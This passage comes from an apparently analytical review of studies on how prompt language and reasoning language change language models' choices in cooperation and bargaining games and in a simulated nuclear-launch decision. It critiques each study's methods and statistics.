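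If a prompt confused a model into choosing at random, its cooperation rate would move towards 50%. GPT-5.4 Nano fits this pattern, cooperating 80% of the time in English and between 46% and 57% in Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Claude Haiku 4.5 does not, because its rate moves away from 50%, from 41% in English to 24% in Vietnamese. Random choice can't explain that drop, though some other kind of confusion could.

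Huynh and colleagues checked that their software recorded the penalties correctly, but point out that this does not test whether the models understood the game. A direct test would ask each model, in the language of the prompt, what penalty it would get in each of the four cases and whether it wants a high or low total. A second test would use a game without a dilemma, in which one option is better for both players whatever happens. A model that often chooses the worse option in Vietnamese but not in English has a comprehension problem.

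Poor understanding of the rules is less likely to explain the bargaining results of Sinha and colleagues, because their rules were in English in every condition. The players could still misunderstand each other's messages, but each proposed trade also appeared in a separate labelled field.

### Wrong languages and unreadable replies

An instruction to speak Punjabi means little if the players ignore it, so Sinha and colleagues ran an automatic language identifier on every turn of the conversations. The table shows the percentage of turns in the required language.

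| | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 97.02 | 92.18 | 94.84 |
| Buy-sell | 93.22 | 94.47 | 89.65 |
| Resource exchange | 97.85 | 94.97 | 90.70 |

These rates are high, although some models still gave their reasons in English. The rates alone do not rule out an effect from replies in the wrong language. An ultimatum game in Punjabi lasted about three turns, so the 5% of turns in another language could have affected up to 16% of the games. That share is larger than the 6-point gap in acceptance between Punjabi and English in the main run.

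The pattern across languages is better evidence. In the ultimatum game, Gujarati had the highest compliance but the lowest acceptance rate, while Hindi had the lowest compliance and the acceptance rate closest to English. Wrong-language replies therefore probably did not cause the drop in acceptance. A researcher could settle this by recalculating the rates without the affected games and reporting compliance for each model.

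Software can also misread a reply even when it is in the right language. When FAIRGAME cannot find a choice in a reply, it asks again up to two more times, then records Option A, which is defection, if it still finds none. A model that gives vague answers in Arabic would therefore seem to defect more in Arabic.

Huynh and colleagues flagged any run in which more than 2% of decisions ended this way. If one run covered all of a model's 40,000 decisions, up to 800 could end this way without the run being flagged. If all 800 were in one language, they would make up 10% of the decisions in that language. That could account for the whole gap of about 8 points between the languages with the highest and lowest average cooperation rates. It could not account for most of GPT-5.4 Nano's 34-point gap between English and Arabic, unless the false defections also provoked a lot of retaliation.

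Detailed records survive only for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for which the software never had to repeat a prompt. Keeping such records for every model and language would take almost no effort and would rule out this explanation.

### A line that the English games did not have

In Sinha and colleagues' main bargaining games, only the Indian-language prompts included the line telling players which language to speak and to negotiate accordingly. A comparison of Punjabi with English therefore combines the effects of an extra instruction, the word "Punjabi" and speaking Punjabi.

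A model may interpret "accordingly" as an instruction to bargain the way Punjabi speakers supposedly do. Sinha and colleagues themselves call these lines persona prompts. This risk was clearest for Marwadi, which they used only in the January version, because of the trader stereotype. But "Punjabi" and "Gujarati" also name both peoples and languages.

Comparing the Indian languages with one another partly avoids this problem, because their prompts all had the same extra line. If the Indian languages give similar results and only English differs, that line could be the whole cause. Two of the clearest results in the main runs fit this pattern. Ultimatum games lasted between 3.0 and 3.1 rounds in the three Indian languages and 2.55 in English. In resource exchange, players traded 18.6 to 18.8 units in the Indian languages and 16.1 in English. Neither measure differed significantly among the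 Indian languages. The extra line tells players to bargain, so it may have made them bargain more.

The opening offers in Punjabi are harder to explain this way. Proposers offered an average of 38.0 units in Punjabi, 43.2 in Gujarati and 45.1 in Hindi, and the Punjabi average differed significantly from the other two. Either the language or its name must have contributed to the lower offers.

Three more conditions would separate these causes. In the first, the prompt would say "You speak and bargain only in English", so that English gets the same extra line. In the second, the prompt would describe the players as Punjabi speakers who bargain in English, so that it mentions Punjabi but the players don't use it. In the third, the game would open with a message in Punjabi, and the prompt would tell the players to answer each message in its own language without naming Punjabi. If offers fall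 in the second condition but not in the third, the models are playing the character of a Punjabi speaker.

### The rephrasing test

Sinha and colleagues tested whether their results depend on how the added line is phrased. They repeated the ultimatum game with two new English phrasings, then with the line in the target language and the rules still in English. The published percentages are consistent with 120 games per language for each English rephrasing and about 360 for the original and target-language versions.

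| | Main run | First rephrasing | Second rephrasing | Line in target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, English | 93.1% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| Acceptance, Hindi | 88.3% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 83.7% |
| Acceptance, Gujarati | 84.4% | 78.3% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| Acceptance, Punjabi | 86.7% | 70.0% | 75.8% | 68.9% |
| Rounds, English | 2.55 | 2.63 | 2.51 | 2.75 |
| Rounds, Hindi | 3.04 | 2.71 | 2.66 | 2.45 |
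| Rounds, Gujarati | 3.10 | 2.82 | 2.93 | 2.39 |
| Rounds, Punjabi | 3.14 | 2.87 | 2.68 | 2.58 |

Every Indian language had a lower acceptance rate than English in every version of the prompt, but the size of the difference varied. The gap between Punjabi and English was 6 points in the main run and between 18 and 23 points in the other three. Rephrasing one line changed Punjabi acceptance by as much as 18 points, about the same as the average gap between Punjabi and English over the four versions. That change, a drop from 86.7% to 68.9%, is about six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

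English acceptance hardly changed, possibly because the English prompt stayed the same. Sinha and colleagues do not print the new phrasings or mention whether the English games had a language line in any of them. If they had none, the four English results come from a single prompt and can't show how sensitive English acceptance is to wording.

Negotiations in all three Indian languages were longer than those in English in the main run, but shorter when the added line was in the target language. The differences were statistically significant both times, so a researcher who ran only one version would have drawn a conclusion that the other contradicts.

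Sinha and colleagues read the test more favourably. They write that absolute values vary only modestly, that the relative pattern replicates, and that the interaction language drives the effects rather than the phrasing or the script. They single out one exception, the proposer's win rate in Punjabi, which was 70.8% with the first rephrasing and between 52% and 57% otherwise.

Their reading is fair for the direction of the acceptance effect and for opening offers, which were lowest in Punjabi in all four versions. But an 18-point change is more than modest, and they do not discuss the reversal in length. Even the gap in opening offers between English and Punjabi shrank from 5.4 units in the main run to 1.6 when the line was in Punjabi, and was no longer significant.

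The acceptance rates also fit poorly with the players' earnings. The players share 100 units if they agree and get nothing if they don't, so a 70% acceptance rate should give them average combined earnings of 70 units. With the first rephrasing, players prompted in Punjabi agreed in 70% of games but earned an average of 96.7 units between them. About 27% of the games therefore had no recorded acceptance but still paid out the full 100 units, apparently to the proposer, and only 3% paid nothing.

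These games may have run out of turns, or the software may have failed to recognise the last reply. The transcripts would show how they ended. If the software failed to recognise replies, part of the drop in acceptance would be a formatting problem. The share of games that paid nothing differs between Punjabi and English by less than 2 points in the first three versions and by 9 points in the last.

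### How much wording matters within one language

The size of a language effect is easier to judge when compared with the effects of changes that keep the language the same. Doubling every penalty is a useful comparison because it gives a player no new reason to cooperate or defect. Switching the personality line is a much stronger change because it alters what the player is supposed to be like. The table, calculated from the results of Huynh and colleagues, shows how many percentage points each change moved cooperation at the original penalties, regardless of direction.

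| | Average pair of languages | Doubling the penalties | Switching the personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 17 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7 | 8 | 24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4 | 2 | 70 |
| Grok 4.20 | 20 | 10 | 32 |

For most of the models, changing the template's language mattered two to three times as much as doubling the penalties, but for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite it mattered no more than doubling did. The figures for doubling are averages over the five languages. Both these and the language figures compare groups of 40 games, so chance inflates them about equally. In four of the five models, a single sentence about personality mattered about as much as the language of the whole prompt, or more.

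Smaller changes had little effect. When Huynh and colleagues printed the penalties for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with three decimal places instead of two, cooperation changed by about 1 point, well within chance. Repeating some of the model's games unchanged moved cooperation by 0.2 to 3.8 points.

None of these comparisons tests a paraphrase of the whole template. The bargaining games come closest, and in them rephrasing a line had about as much effect as changing the language.

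The order and labels of the options are another source of error. Cooperation was always Option B in these FAIRGAME games, so a model that tends to pick the first option it reads, or the letter A, will look like a defector. If that habit is stronger in Arabic, Arabic will seem to make the model defect more. Affonso's random letter pairs control for the labels. Presenting the cooperative option first in half of the games would control for the order and allow its effect to be measured within each language.

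### Several independent translations per language

To separate the effect of language from that of wording, a researcher needs several prompt templates in each language, with as many in English as in the others, by writers who have not seen one another's work. The writers should start from a table of the payoffs and a list of rules, because if they start from an English text, the templates in every other language will be translations.

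A second group of native speakers should then read each version with no other information and say what the player's goal is, which outcome is best for the player, and whom a cooperative player cooperates with. Before any model plays, the researcher should correct any version these readers misunderstand, but keep the remaining differences in style, since the purpose is to measure how much they matter.

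The number of versions limits how precisely anyone can measure a language effect. Even with unlimited games, the standard error of the gap between two languages is

standard error = s × √(2 / k)

where s is the standard deviation between versions in the same language and k is the number of versions per language. Punjabi acceptance had a standard deviation of about 8 points over the four versions of the bargaining prompt. If both languages varied that much, the standard error would be 11 points with one version each and 5 points with five. A gap of 10 points would therefore mean little in a study with a single translation.

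A simple test follows from the same idea. The researcher averages the results for each version, shuffles the language labels among the versions, and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. With three versions in each of two languages, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. Four versions per language, the fewest that can reach the usual threshold of 0.05, allow 70 ways and a minimum of 0.029. Five allow 252 and a minimum of 0.008. A mixed-effects analysis can make better use of the data, but it also needs more than one version per language.

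The four versions of the ultimatum prompt are just enough to try this. Across the versions, average opening offers ranged from 37.4 to 41.1 units in Punjabi and from 41.4 to 43.3 in English. These ranges don't overlap, which gives a p-value of 0.029. The ranges for acceptance don't overlap either, and the p-value is the same. The ranges for negotiation length overlap, and the difference is not significant. These p-values are too low, however, because one team wrote all four versions around the same English rules and may never have changed the English prompt.

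## Whether the effect depends on dividing or creating value

All four versions of that prompt were for the ultimatum game, and language may have a different effect in other games. In both versions of their paper, Sinha and colleagues claim that Indian languages make bargaining less stable in distributive games and encourage wider exploration in integrative ones.

The claim rests on two distributive games and one labelled integrative, and it compares different measurements. "Stability" refers mainly to how often the players agree, while "exploration" refers to how many units they trade, which is measured only in the resource exchange game. To show that the type of game matters, an experimenter would need to take the same measurement in both types and find that language changes it differently.

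### Two distributive games, two results

Acceptance rate is the obvious measurement to compare because every game has one. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement, excluding Marwadi.

| | English | Hindi | Gujarati | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, January | 98.2 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 96.0 |
| Ultimatum, revised | 93.1 | 88.3 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| Buy-sell, January | 97.4 | 100 | 98.2 | 100 |
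| Resource exchange, January | 95.9 | 92.1 | 94.0 | 90.6 |

In the revised ultimatum games, the players agreed significantly less often in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English. The difference for Hindi was not significant. This fits the claim about distributive games, but the results of the buy-sell game do not. The players almost always made a deal in that game in every language, and the only significant difference in its revised version was that negotiations lasted about a third of a round longer in Punjabi than in English.

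In January, the players also agreed less often in every Indian language when they exchanged resources. By this measure, the ultimatum game is more like the supposedly integrative game than the other distributive one.

The buy-sell game may be unable to show a language effect on agreement, because any price between 40 and 60 suits both players and weak models also accept prices outside that range. Players also see less of the split than in the ultimatum game, where a responder offered 20 of 100 units knows that the split is unequal. A buyer who pays 55 does not know that the seller would have taken 40. If language mainly affects how models react to unfairness, it would matter more in the ultimatum game, even though both games are distributive.

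Opening offers are even less consistent. In the revised ultimatum games, the average offer was lowest in Punjabi, followed by Gujarati, English and Hindi. In January, the order was the reverse, with Punjabi highest at 24.1 and Hindi lowest at 15.5.

The average English offer also doubled between the versions, from 21.7 to 43.3, although the game and the models were the same. The January offers had a standard deviation of about 24, roughly what would result if half of them were near 43 and the software had recorded the other half as zero. Such an error would make the January offers unusable, including the low Hindi ones that Sinha and colleagues took as partial support for one of their predictions.

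### More trade without more value

The evidence for richer integrative bargaining is the volume of trade, the number of units exchanged. In the revised version, players exchanged an average of 16.05 units in English and between 18.6 and 18.8 in the Indian languages. The January games had a similar gap of 1.7 to 2.9 units, making this one of the study's steadier findings. However, the gap could be caused by the extra instruction to bargain, which only the Indian-language prompts contained.

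The players' payoffs in resource exchange add up to 60 whatever they trade, so the additional trade created no measured value and the game, as scored, is distributive.

In their prompt, Bianchi and colleagues tell the models that more resources are always better. A player who follows this should refuse any trade that lowers its total number of resources. Its opponent should do the same, so they can only agree on even swaps, which leave both totals unchanged.

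Most of the January games seem to have ended level. The English win rate of 21.62% fits 8 wins for the first player in 37 decided games, out of 98 in total, which would mean about six games in ten had no winner.

Trade would create value if the scoring rule gave players one point for each pair of one X and one Y. Each player starts with 25 units of one resource and 5 of the other, so each can make five pairs before trading. The table compares this rule with the published one, listing the first player's score before the second's.

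| Trade | Score by total units | Score by pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 30 | 5, 5 |
| 10 X for 3 Y | 23, 37 | 8, 15 |
| 10 X for 10 Y | 30, 30 | 15, 15 |

GPT-4 often offered 10 X for 3 Y, a trade that benefits both players under the pairs rule. The reason GPT-4 gave for such offers was to diversify its portfolio, and Bianchi and colleagues point out that the goal is vague enough to allow this. But some trades may just be mistakes. In one game, GPT-4 described a trade that would leave it with 29 units as an improvement on its original 30.

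If the players had scored by pairs and made only even swaps of up to ten units each way, every additional unit exchanged would have added one pair to their joint score. The average volumes would then correspond to about 26 pairs in English and 29 in the Indian languages, a real advantage for the Indian languages. But the models were not given this goal, and they might have traded differently if they had been.

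The ultimatum game has more joint value at stake than resource exchange. The drop in acceptance from English to Gujarati should lower the players' combined payoff by nearly nine units per game. In resource exchange, failing to agree does not lower their combined payoff.

### Earnings without a recorded agreement

That loss does not appear in the revised ultimatum results. In the main run, as in the rephrased versions, the players earned more than their acceptance rates would allow if a failed negotiation paid nothing. In English, they agreed in 93.1% of games but earned 98.3 units between them. The January figures are consistent with a failed negotiation paying nothing in all five languages. In English, for example, the players agreed in 98.25% of games and earned 98.24 units between them.

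One possible explanation is the definition of acceptance. Sinha and colleagues define it as the share of proposals that the second player accepts, but the platform's rules allow either player to accept. If the second player makes a counteroffer and the first player accepts it, this definition doesn't count the deal.

The responders' earnings make this unlikely to be the main explanation. In the first rephrasing of the Punjabi prompt, about 27% of the games paid out without a recorded acceptance. Responders earned an average of 22 units over all games, and the average opening offer was 37. If those games had given responders 40 units each, responders would have earned only about 16 in the deals recorded as accepted, less than half the average opening offer.

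A better explanation is that the proposer, who starts with all 100 units, kept them when a game ended without a deal, and the software recorded them as earnings. The responder would then have earned about 31 units per accepted deal, which is more plausible.

If this is right, the published results overstate what proposers earned, especially where agreement was rarest. Scoring a failed negotiation as zero for both players would lower the proposer's average by about 5 units in English and by roughly 10 to 13 in the main Punjabi run. Sinha and colleagues found no significant difference in earnings between English and the Indian languages in the main run, but this correction might change that result.

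### How an opening offer reaches the final price

A language could change the outcome of a negotiation just by changing the first offer. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to split the difference, proposing a price close to the average of the last two offers. Suppose that a seller asks for 60, a buyer offers 42, and both then follow this rule exactly. The next offers are 51, 46.5 and 48.75, and they settle at 48. In general,

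final price = (first offer + 2 × second offer) / 3

If the seller had opened at 66 and the buyer had still replied with 42, the price would have settled at 50. The final price rises by a third of any increase in the opening price, and by more if the higher opening price also raises the buyer's reply.

Final prices follow first prices closely. In the English games that Bianchi and colleagues ran, the rank correlation between the two was 0.716, where 1 means that ranking the games by either price gives the same order. Part of this correlation may come from the seller's costs, which varied from game to game and could have raised both prices.

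In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3 235B negotiate the purchase of a car in English. The players had to settle ten terms, including the price, the delivery date and the warranty, and each player had private weights for how important each term was. In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price depended strongly on the first price that either player proposed and only weakly on the buyer's or the seller's weight for price.

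A prompt language that makes sellers open higher could therefore raise prices without changing anything else about how they bargain. The low Punjabi offers in the ultimatum game may be an effect of this kind, but responders did not earn significantly less in Punjabi than in English in the main run.

When Sinha and colleagues wrote the added line in the target language, responders earned about 10 units less in Punjabi than in English. Opening offers hardly differed, so they can explain little of this gap. If responders earned nothing without a recorded acceptance, they averaged about 40 units per accepted deal in both languages, and the gap comes almost entirely from their accepting less often in Punjabi.

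### Price bargaining in Korean

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, found the opposite of what the claim about distributive games suggests. They had two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over second-hand goods and housing in English and Korean. The copies reached agreement in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. The agreement rate was higher in Korean in 11 of the 12 scenarios, and in the twelfth every negotiation ended in agreement in both languages.

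The researchers also varied whether the seller needed cash quickly and whether the buyer was cooperative, headstrong or neutral. Cooperative buyers nearly always made a deal. The difference between languages came from the headstrong and neutral buyers.

| Buyer | Agreement in English | Agreement in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

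Like the buy-sell game, these negotiations divide value rather than create it, but a deal is harder to reach. Each player has a private target price, and the buyer's is below the seller's, so they can agree only if at least one of them gives up its target. English-speaking buyers often treated theirs as a strict limit and walked away. Whether language affects agreement may therefore depend more on how hard a deal is to reach than on whether the players are dividing or creating value.

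Neither prompt named a language or told the players which one to use, which avoids one weakness of the Indian-language experiments. But Eom and Khandwekar also translated the descriptions of the buyer's personality and the seller's need for cash, and "headstrong" may sound milder in Korean.

That cannot explain the whole difference. Neutral buyers had no personality line, yet with a seller who was in no hurry, they made a deal in 4 of 36 negotiations in English and 18 of 36 in Korean. The translation of "target price" could still matter if the English phrase reads more like a limit than the Korean one does.

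The experiment is also a check on the opening-offer explanation, because the seller always opened at the listed price. Buyers' first offers were almost the same in both languages, but Korean-speaking sellers then conceded more, by about a third of the distance between the two targets.

Agreed prices were also lower in Korean, but Eom and Khandwekar caution against making much of this because the deals in each language came from different negotiations. This is less of a problem for cooperative buyers, who nearly always reached a deal. On a scale from 0 (the buyer's target) to 1 (the seller's), they paid an average of 0.94 in English and 0.70 in Korean when the seller was in no hurry, and 0.75 in English and 0.43 in Korean when the seller needed cash. Language can therefore change the agreed price even when the first price stays the same.

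With Qwen3.7 Flash in both roles, agreement rose from 34.7% in English to 48.6% in Korean, but the margin of error for the increase extends down to zero. Sellers again conceded more in Korean. Two models and one translation are too few to show that Korean has this effect in general, but the results are enough to reject the idea that languages other than English always make distributive bargaining less stable.

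### Multilingual games with real joint gains

The public goods game is a better test of value creation than resource exchange. When a player contributes 10 units, the group gains 10 × (r − 1) units, which is 1 unit when r is 1.1 and 19 units when r is 2.9. In the small experiment by Huynh and colleagues, contributions often ended lower in Vietnamese than in English, so the Vietnamese groups created less value. We would expect the opposite if languages other than English encouraged richer play whenever there is value to create.

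In most rounds, all three models contributed more as r rose, in both languages. They evidently responded to the incentive, so they are unlikely to have completely misunderstood the Vietnamese rules.

The prisoner's dilemma also has joint gains, since the two players' penalties add up to 4 if both cooperate and 12 if both defect. In the latest FAIRGAME experiment, average cooperation was highest in English, although only one of the five models cooperated most in English. The players could not discuss their choices or propose a trade, so the results provide little evidence about integrative negotiation, where the difficulty is finding out what the other side values.

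*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which players can gain by cooperating and can talk to each other. Five players, all copies of the same language model, fish from one lake and talk after each month's catch. The remaining stock doubles every month, up to 100 tons, but collapses if it falls below 5 tons. If the players together catch 50 tons a month from a full lake, they get 600 tons in a year, compared with 100 tons if they empty it in the first month.

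The researchers ran this game with Japanese instructions because they expected text from a more collectivist culture to encourage cooperation. They translated the instructions by machine, and a non-native Japanese speaker checked part of the translation. With five runs per model, they could detect only a very large effect, and with one translation, they could not separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translation's wording.

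*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov et al., 2025) extends the evidence to negotiation games in German and Italian. Outside such dialogue games, the car purchase that Cosentino and colleagues designed would be a good basis for a multilingual test, because a buyer who cares most about the warranty and a seller who cares most about the price can both gain from a trade. It also shows why trade volume is a poor measure of value, since sellers often gave up the car model or interior they preferred but got almost the same price as sellers who had not.

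Cosentino and colleagues measure how far each deal falls from the nearest efficient one, where no change could help one player without hurting the other. In their English games, the average distance fell from 0.084 to 0.053 when each player received a ranked summary of the other's preferences. An experimenter could run the same negotiations in Hindi or Korean and compare the change in distance with this 0.031 drop. If the distance shrank in the new language while agreement in a purely distributive game fell, that would be the first direct support for the contrast that Sinha and colleagues propose.

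## Whether the effect survives when models reason

None of the four models in the Indian-language bargaining games was built to reason at length before answering, and Sinha and colleagues told them to give only a short summary of their reasoning. Many newer models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer.

If a model bargains in Punjabi but reasons in English, Punjabi customs may have little influence on its decisions, and the language effect should shrink. If it also reasons in Punjabi, its offers draw on far more Punjabi text, so the effect could grow. Reasoning in any language might also weaken a strategic prior, because a model that works out the payoffs has less need of a default strategy.

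### Three dialogue games with reasoning on and off

Hakimov and colleagues had copies of the same model play each other in English, German and Italian, with the model's reasoning mode on or off. They used three games:

- Deal or No Deal: the players divide items such as books, hats and balls, which each of them values differently. They exchange messages and then submit secret proposals. If the proposals conflict, both get nothing.
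- Clean Up: each player sees only its own grid of letters, and the players have to move the letters until the two grids match.
- Air Balloon Survival: the players agree on which items to keep in a sinking balloon without exceeding a weight limit. Each player has private values for the items.

The researchers created 40, 27 and 36 versions of the three games and used the same versions in every language. Their score ranges from 0 to 100 and combines the share of games the models completed within the rules with the quality of the results.

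The table gives each model's average score and its language gap, which is calculated from the published scores. The language gap is the difference between a model's scores in its best and worst languages within a game, averaged over the three games.

| | Score, reasoning off | Score, reasoning on | Language gap, off | Language gap, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
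| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 19.0 | 75.0 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 | 19.5 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 | 19.5 |

Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models, and on average it helped most in German. GPT-5 gained 31.4 points, a relative increase of about half, though the abstract gives it as 31.4%. GPT-5 also cost almost four times as much to run with reasoning on.

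Llama did worse with reasoning, but its reasoning version is a separate model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Hakimov and colleagues suspect that this training caused the decline. In one game played in German, the model's reasoning mixed eight languages.

The language gap hardly changed. It shrank in four models and grew in two, and the average over all six fell from about 12 points to about 11. Each score comes from only 27 to 40 games, so much of the gap could be chance. If results varied from game to game with a standard deviation of 30 points, a model that played equally well in three languages would still, on average, score about 9 points higher in its best language than in its worst.

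The gap between models shrank much more with reasoning than the gap between languages did. In the same game and language, the best and worst of the three commercial models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude 4) were 42 points apart on average without reasoning and 11 points apart with it. The average gap between languages for these models fell only from 8 to 7 points. The model effect was therefore about five times the language effect without reasoning, but about one and a half times with it.

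That comparison depends on leaving out the weak models. When Llama and Nemotron are included, the gap between models with reasoning on is about 87 points. The three commercial models also scored close to 100 in several games, which leaves little room for differences between them. Still, the results suggest that among strong reasoning models, language may matter nearly as much as the choice of model.

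However, these scores measure how well the models play, not how they prefer to play. In Deal or No Deal, the score does not record which player got more, so a language could make the first player greedier without changing the score. A lower score in Italian could also mean that a model broke the formatting rules more often. None of the three games is purely about dividing a fixed amount, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning would affect the prices that sellers get.

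"Reasoning off" refers only to the model's own reasoning mode. In some of the balloon games, the prompt told players to write down their strategic reasoning before each proposal, even with that mode off.

### Which language the models reason in

Claude 4 reasoned in the language of the game 84% of the time in both German and Italian. The open-weight models reasoned almost entirely in English, using the language of the game only 6% of the time in German and 3% in Italian, although they nearly always wrote their messages to the other player in that language.

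Hakimov and colleagues conclude that leading commercial models reason in the language of the task, but Claude 4 is the only one they could check, because OpenAI does not reveal the reasoning of the GPT-5 models.

If reasoning in English protected a model from the prompt language's influence, the open-weight models should have had smaller language gaps than Claude 4. With reasoning on, Qwen-3's gap was slightly smaller than Claude 4's (8.2 points versus 9.6), but the other open-weight models had larger gaps. GPT-OSS 120B, which the researchers tested only with reasoning on, had a gap of 17.1 points. This comparison is not decisive, because weaker comprehension of German and Italian may have widened the open-weight models' gaps.

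In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the reasoning language more directly, in mathematics, with four open-weight reasoning models. The larger models usually reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. Tam and colleagues call English and Chinese "reasoning hubs". For questions in Japanese or Korean, the models reasoned either in that language or in a better-resourced one such as Chinese. For questions in Swahili or Telugu, they switched to English.

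To change the reasoning language, Tam and colleagues wrote the first word or phrase of the model's reasoning, such as "Okay" for English or "Primero" for Spanish, and let the model continue. The table shows the average percentage of 500 mathematics problems that the models solved.

| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7 | 85.9 |
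| Spanish | 88.0 | 72.5 |
| Russian | 86.7 | 81.6 |
| Korean | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| Japanese | 84.9 | 66.3 |
| Telugu | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Swahili | 57.4 | 25.9 |

Accuracy varied by 31 points across languages when the models reasoned in English and by 60 points when they reasoned in the language of the question. For this kind of task, reasoning in English roughly halves the language effect. It helped the strongest of the four models, QwQ-32B, much less, raising its accuracy by only 5 points on average.

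The reasoning language also changed how often a model checked its work. On problems written in English, the smallest model checked its intermediate results about seven times per problem when it reasoned in English but less than once when it reasoned in Spanish. A model that skips such checks while negotiating may fail to notice that an offer is bad. Its play would then differ between languages for a reason unrelated to Spanish customs.

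Tam and colleagues' tests on culture and safety are also relevant, because a strategic prior is closer to a value than to a skill. They report that reasoning in the local language helps with questions about culture, but only slightly, with average gains of 1.0 point for Southern Europe and 2.9 points for Oceania.

They also report that models are less likely to produce toxic content when they reason outside the hub languages. This held for QwQ-32B in most of the languages, but averaged over all four models, harmful requests succeeded slightly more often with local-language reasoning in four of seven languages. These results give little reason to expect a model's values to change much with the language it reasons in.

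### Launch decisions in Japanese

The strongest evidence that the reasoning language can change a decision comes from Touchent's nuclear scenario. The scenario is a crisis decision rather than a bargaining game, because the model makes a single choice and nobody responds to it.

The model advises Alpha, which competes with Beta for a resource called oranium. The prompt describes the same nine rounds of escalation in every run. The model then chooses Alpha's action in the tenth and last round, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch). Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so a launch guarantees victory without retaliation. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or morality.

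Touchent varied how much Alpha needs the launch. In the "desperate" scenario, Alpha controls 10% of the oranium and Beta 55%, and Alpha can win only by launching. In the "balanced" scenario, each controls 30%. In the "dominant" scenario, Alpha has 55% and Beta 10%, so Alpha will win without launching. Nine models faced each scenario 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese. Those that could reason did so at low effort. The table gives launch rates in the dominant scenario, in per cent, for five of the models.

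| | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79 | 85 | 68 | 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in this scenario, but in the desperate one its launch rate fell from 90% in English to 43% in Japanese. Touchent found no language effect in GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2. Most of these launched almost every time in English, and Touchent argues that language can only change the decision of a model that already hesitates. Hesitation may be necessary for a language effect, but it isn't sufficient, because Gemini Flash 3 hesitated in English and launched slightly more often in Japanese.

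A French prompt lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate by 40 percentage points and raised Gemini Pro 3.1's by 47, so French did not move the models in the same direction. Averaged over all nine models, launch rates in the dominant scenario ranged only from 53% in Japanese to 65% in Portuguese, while the averages for individual models ranged from 0% to 99%. As in the latest FAIRGAME data, language has little effect on average but a large effect on a few models.

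To separate the effect of the prompt language from that of the reasoning language, Touchent reran the dominant scenario with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and told the model which language to use for all its analysis. Each launch rate below comes from 30 runs.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

Both the reasoning language and the prompt language seem to affect the launch rate, with the reasoning language having about three times the effect on average. Switching the reasoning to Japanese lowered the rate by 56 percentage points with an English prompt and by 73 with a Japanese one, so Touchent's conclusion that the reasoning language drives the effect is well supported. Touchent also concludes that the prompt language does not, which is too strong. When the model reasoned in Japanese, switching the prompt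 from English to Japanese lowered the rate from 37% to 7% (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.01).

The instruction itself also had a large effect. Without it, the model launched 40% of the time in English and never in Japanese. When told to reason in the language of the prompt, it launched 93% of the time in English and 7% in Japanese, which more than doubled the gap between the languages. This supports the idea that reasoning can strengthen a language effect. It also shows how much wording can matter, because adding one sentence raised the English launch rate by 53 points, nearly as much as switching the reasoning language changed it.

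Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations mentioned morality or the deaths a launch would cause in 80% of Japanese runs in the dominant scenario, compared with 43% of English runs. The model launched in 1 of the 13 English runs where it mentioned either, and in 11 of the 17 where it mentioned neither.

This does not show that the moral reasoning caused the restraint. The reply format puts the chosen level before the explanation, so the model may have chosen first and justified the choice afterwards. It may also have reasoned privately beforehand, in a language that Touchent could not observe.

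The instruction names a language, as the bargaining prompts of Sinha and colleagues do, so the model may be acting as a Japanese adviser. The method that Tam and colleagues used avoids this, because starting the model's reasoning with a Japanese word sets the reasoning language without mentioning Japan. This requires control over the start of the reasoning, which is easiest with open-weight models.

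The launch study predicts that a language-specific prior should affect bargaining most when a model reasons in that language and is undecided between two options. But it gives no reason to expect such a prior about money. Touchent suggests that Japanese text associates nuclear weapons with their victims' suffering, and the price of a household object is unlikely to have comparable associations.

### Shared concepts inside the models

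Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, have asked whether models represent the same idea the same way across languages. If they do, an unfair offer in Punjabi should activate mostly the same internal features as an unfair offer in English, which makes a prior tied to either language less likely.

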